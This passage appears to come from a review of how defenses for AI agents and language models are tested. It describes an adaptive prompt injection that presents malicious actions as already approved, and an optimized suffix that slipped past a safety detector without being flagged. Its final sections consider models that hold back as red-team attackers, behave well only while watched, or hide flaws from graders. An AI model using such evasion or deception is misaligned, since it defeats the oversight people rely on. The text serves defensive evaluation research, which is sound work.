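Their own first test covered only a small part of this. They tested Progent, a defense, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent's designers had reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent uses a language model to update its rules as the agent works, and the adaptive attack targeted that model by describing the malicious action as a routine step that had already been approved. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

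| Application | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, but an attacker can use whichever works better in each application, so 4.8% is a fairer average than 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues think the reassuring wording also made the agent less likely to obey, and they acknowledge that their low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They used one attack template and eight user tasks per application, and they did not try gradient-based search or an attack confined to permitted actions.

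Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Rules about actions don't protect against harm in the text itself, such as a misleading summary. The researchers' caution about the result is more notable because they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defense.

### A detector that failed its designers' test

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) published a successful attack on their own detector. The detector learns only from harmless examples, so it doesn't depend on a list of attacks. It represents a model's activations with a small number of active features, groups the harmless examples into clusters, and flags a new item if it is far from the center of its nearest cluster. On Llama 3 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.937 and caught 46% of harmful items at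 a false positive rate of 5%.

The adaptive test added an optimized suffix to harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with Llama 3 8B and 47 of 50 with the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. The suffix was optimized only to stop the model from refusing, without using the detector's score, so an attacker who used that score should do at least as well.

Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the method detects new harmful inputs that nobody has adapted to evade it. They also report that, before recalibration, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of harmless text from unfamiliar sources, depending on the model. However, the attack results are in an appendix, and the abstract does not mention them.

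### What a failed attack is worth

If Chen and colleagues' attack had failed, readers would have learned much less from it. Suppose half of all proposed defenses are breakable, and a designer's own attack succeeds against one in five of those. If that attack fails, the chance that the defense is breakable falls only from 50% to 44%. If instead the attack comes from an independent team that breaks nine in ten breakable defenses, a failure lowers the chance from 50% to 9%.

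These figures are invented, but designers' tests of their own defenses have a poor record, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with thirteen image defenses. Designers may overlook the same weakness when they build a defense and when they attack it. They also have reason to stop testing once an attack fails, and a defense that its designer manages to break is less likely to be published.

A control makes a failed attack more informative. The attack search that FLTrust's designers ran failed against their full rule but succeeded against a weakened version. Had it failed against both, it would have provided almost no evidence that the full rule was robust.

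### When the model is more capable than its testers

Clymer and colleagues require red-team members to be more competent, on average, than the attackers they stand in for. A developer can meet that condition when the attackers are novices, but no human team can meet it when the attacker is a model more capable than any available tester. Another copy of the model could play the attacker, but if it shared the model's harmful aims, it might hold back, and the testers could wrongly conclude that the defense is strong.

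Their safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as it will in use. Singh's attackers were separate from the system under test, but the proof depends only on what the evaluator sees and what the attacker can do later, so it would also apply to a model that behaved well until testing seemed to be over. Restricting the model's access to tools and data limits the damage it can do, even if testers haven't foreseen its methods, as long as it doesn't get around the restrictions.

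Testers must also be able to recognize misconduct. If a model hides a flaw in a long program that nobody can fully check, testers may record a success. Suppose graders find no harm in 300 tasks. They could conclude that the true rate is below about 1% if they caught every harmful result, but if they know they notice only one in ten, they can conclude only that it is below about 10%.
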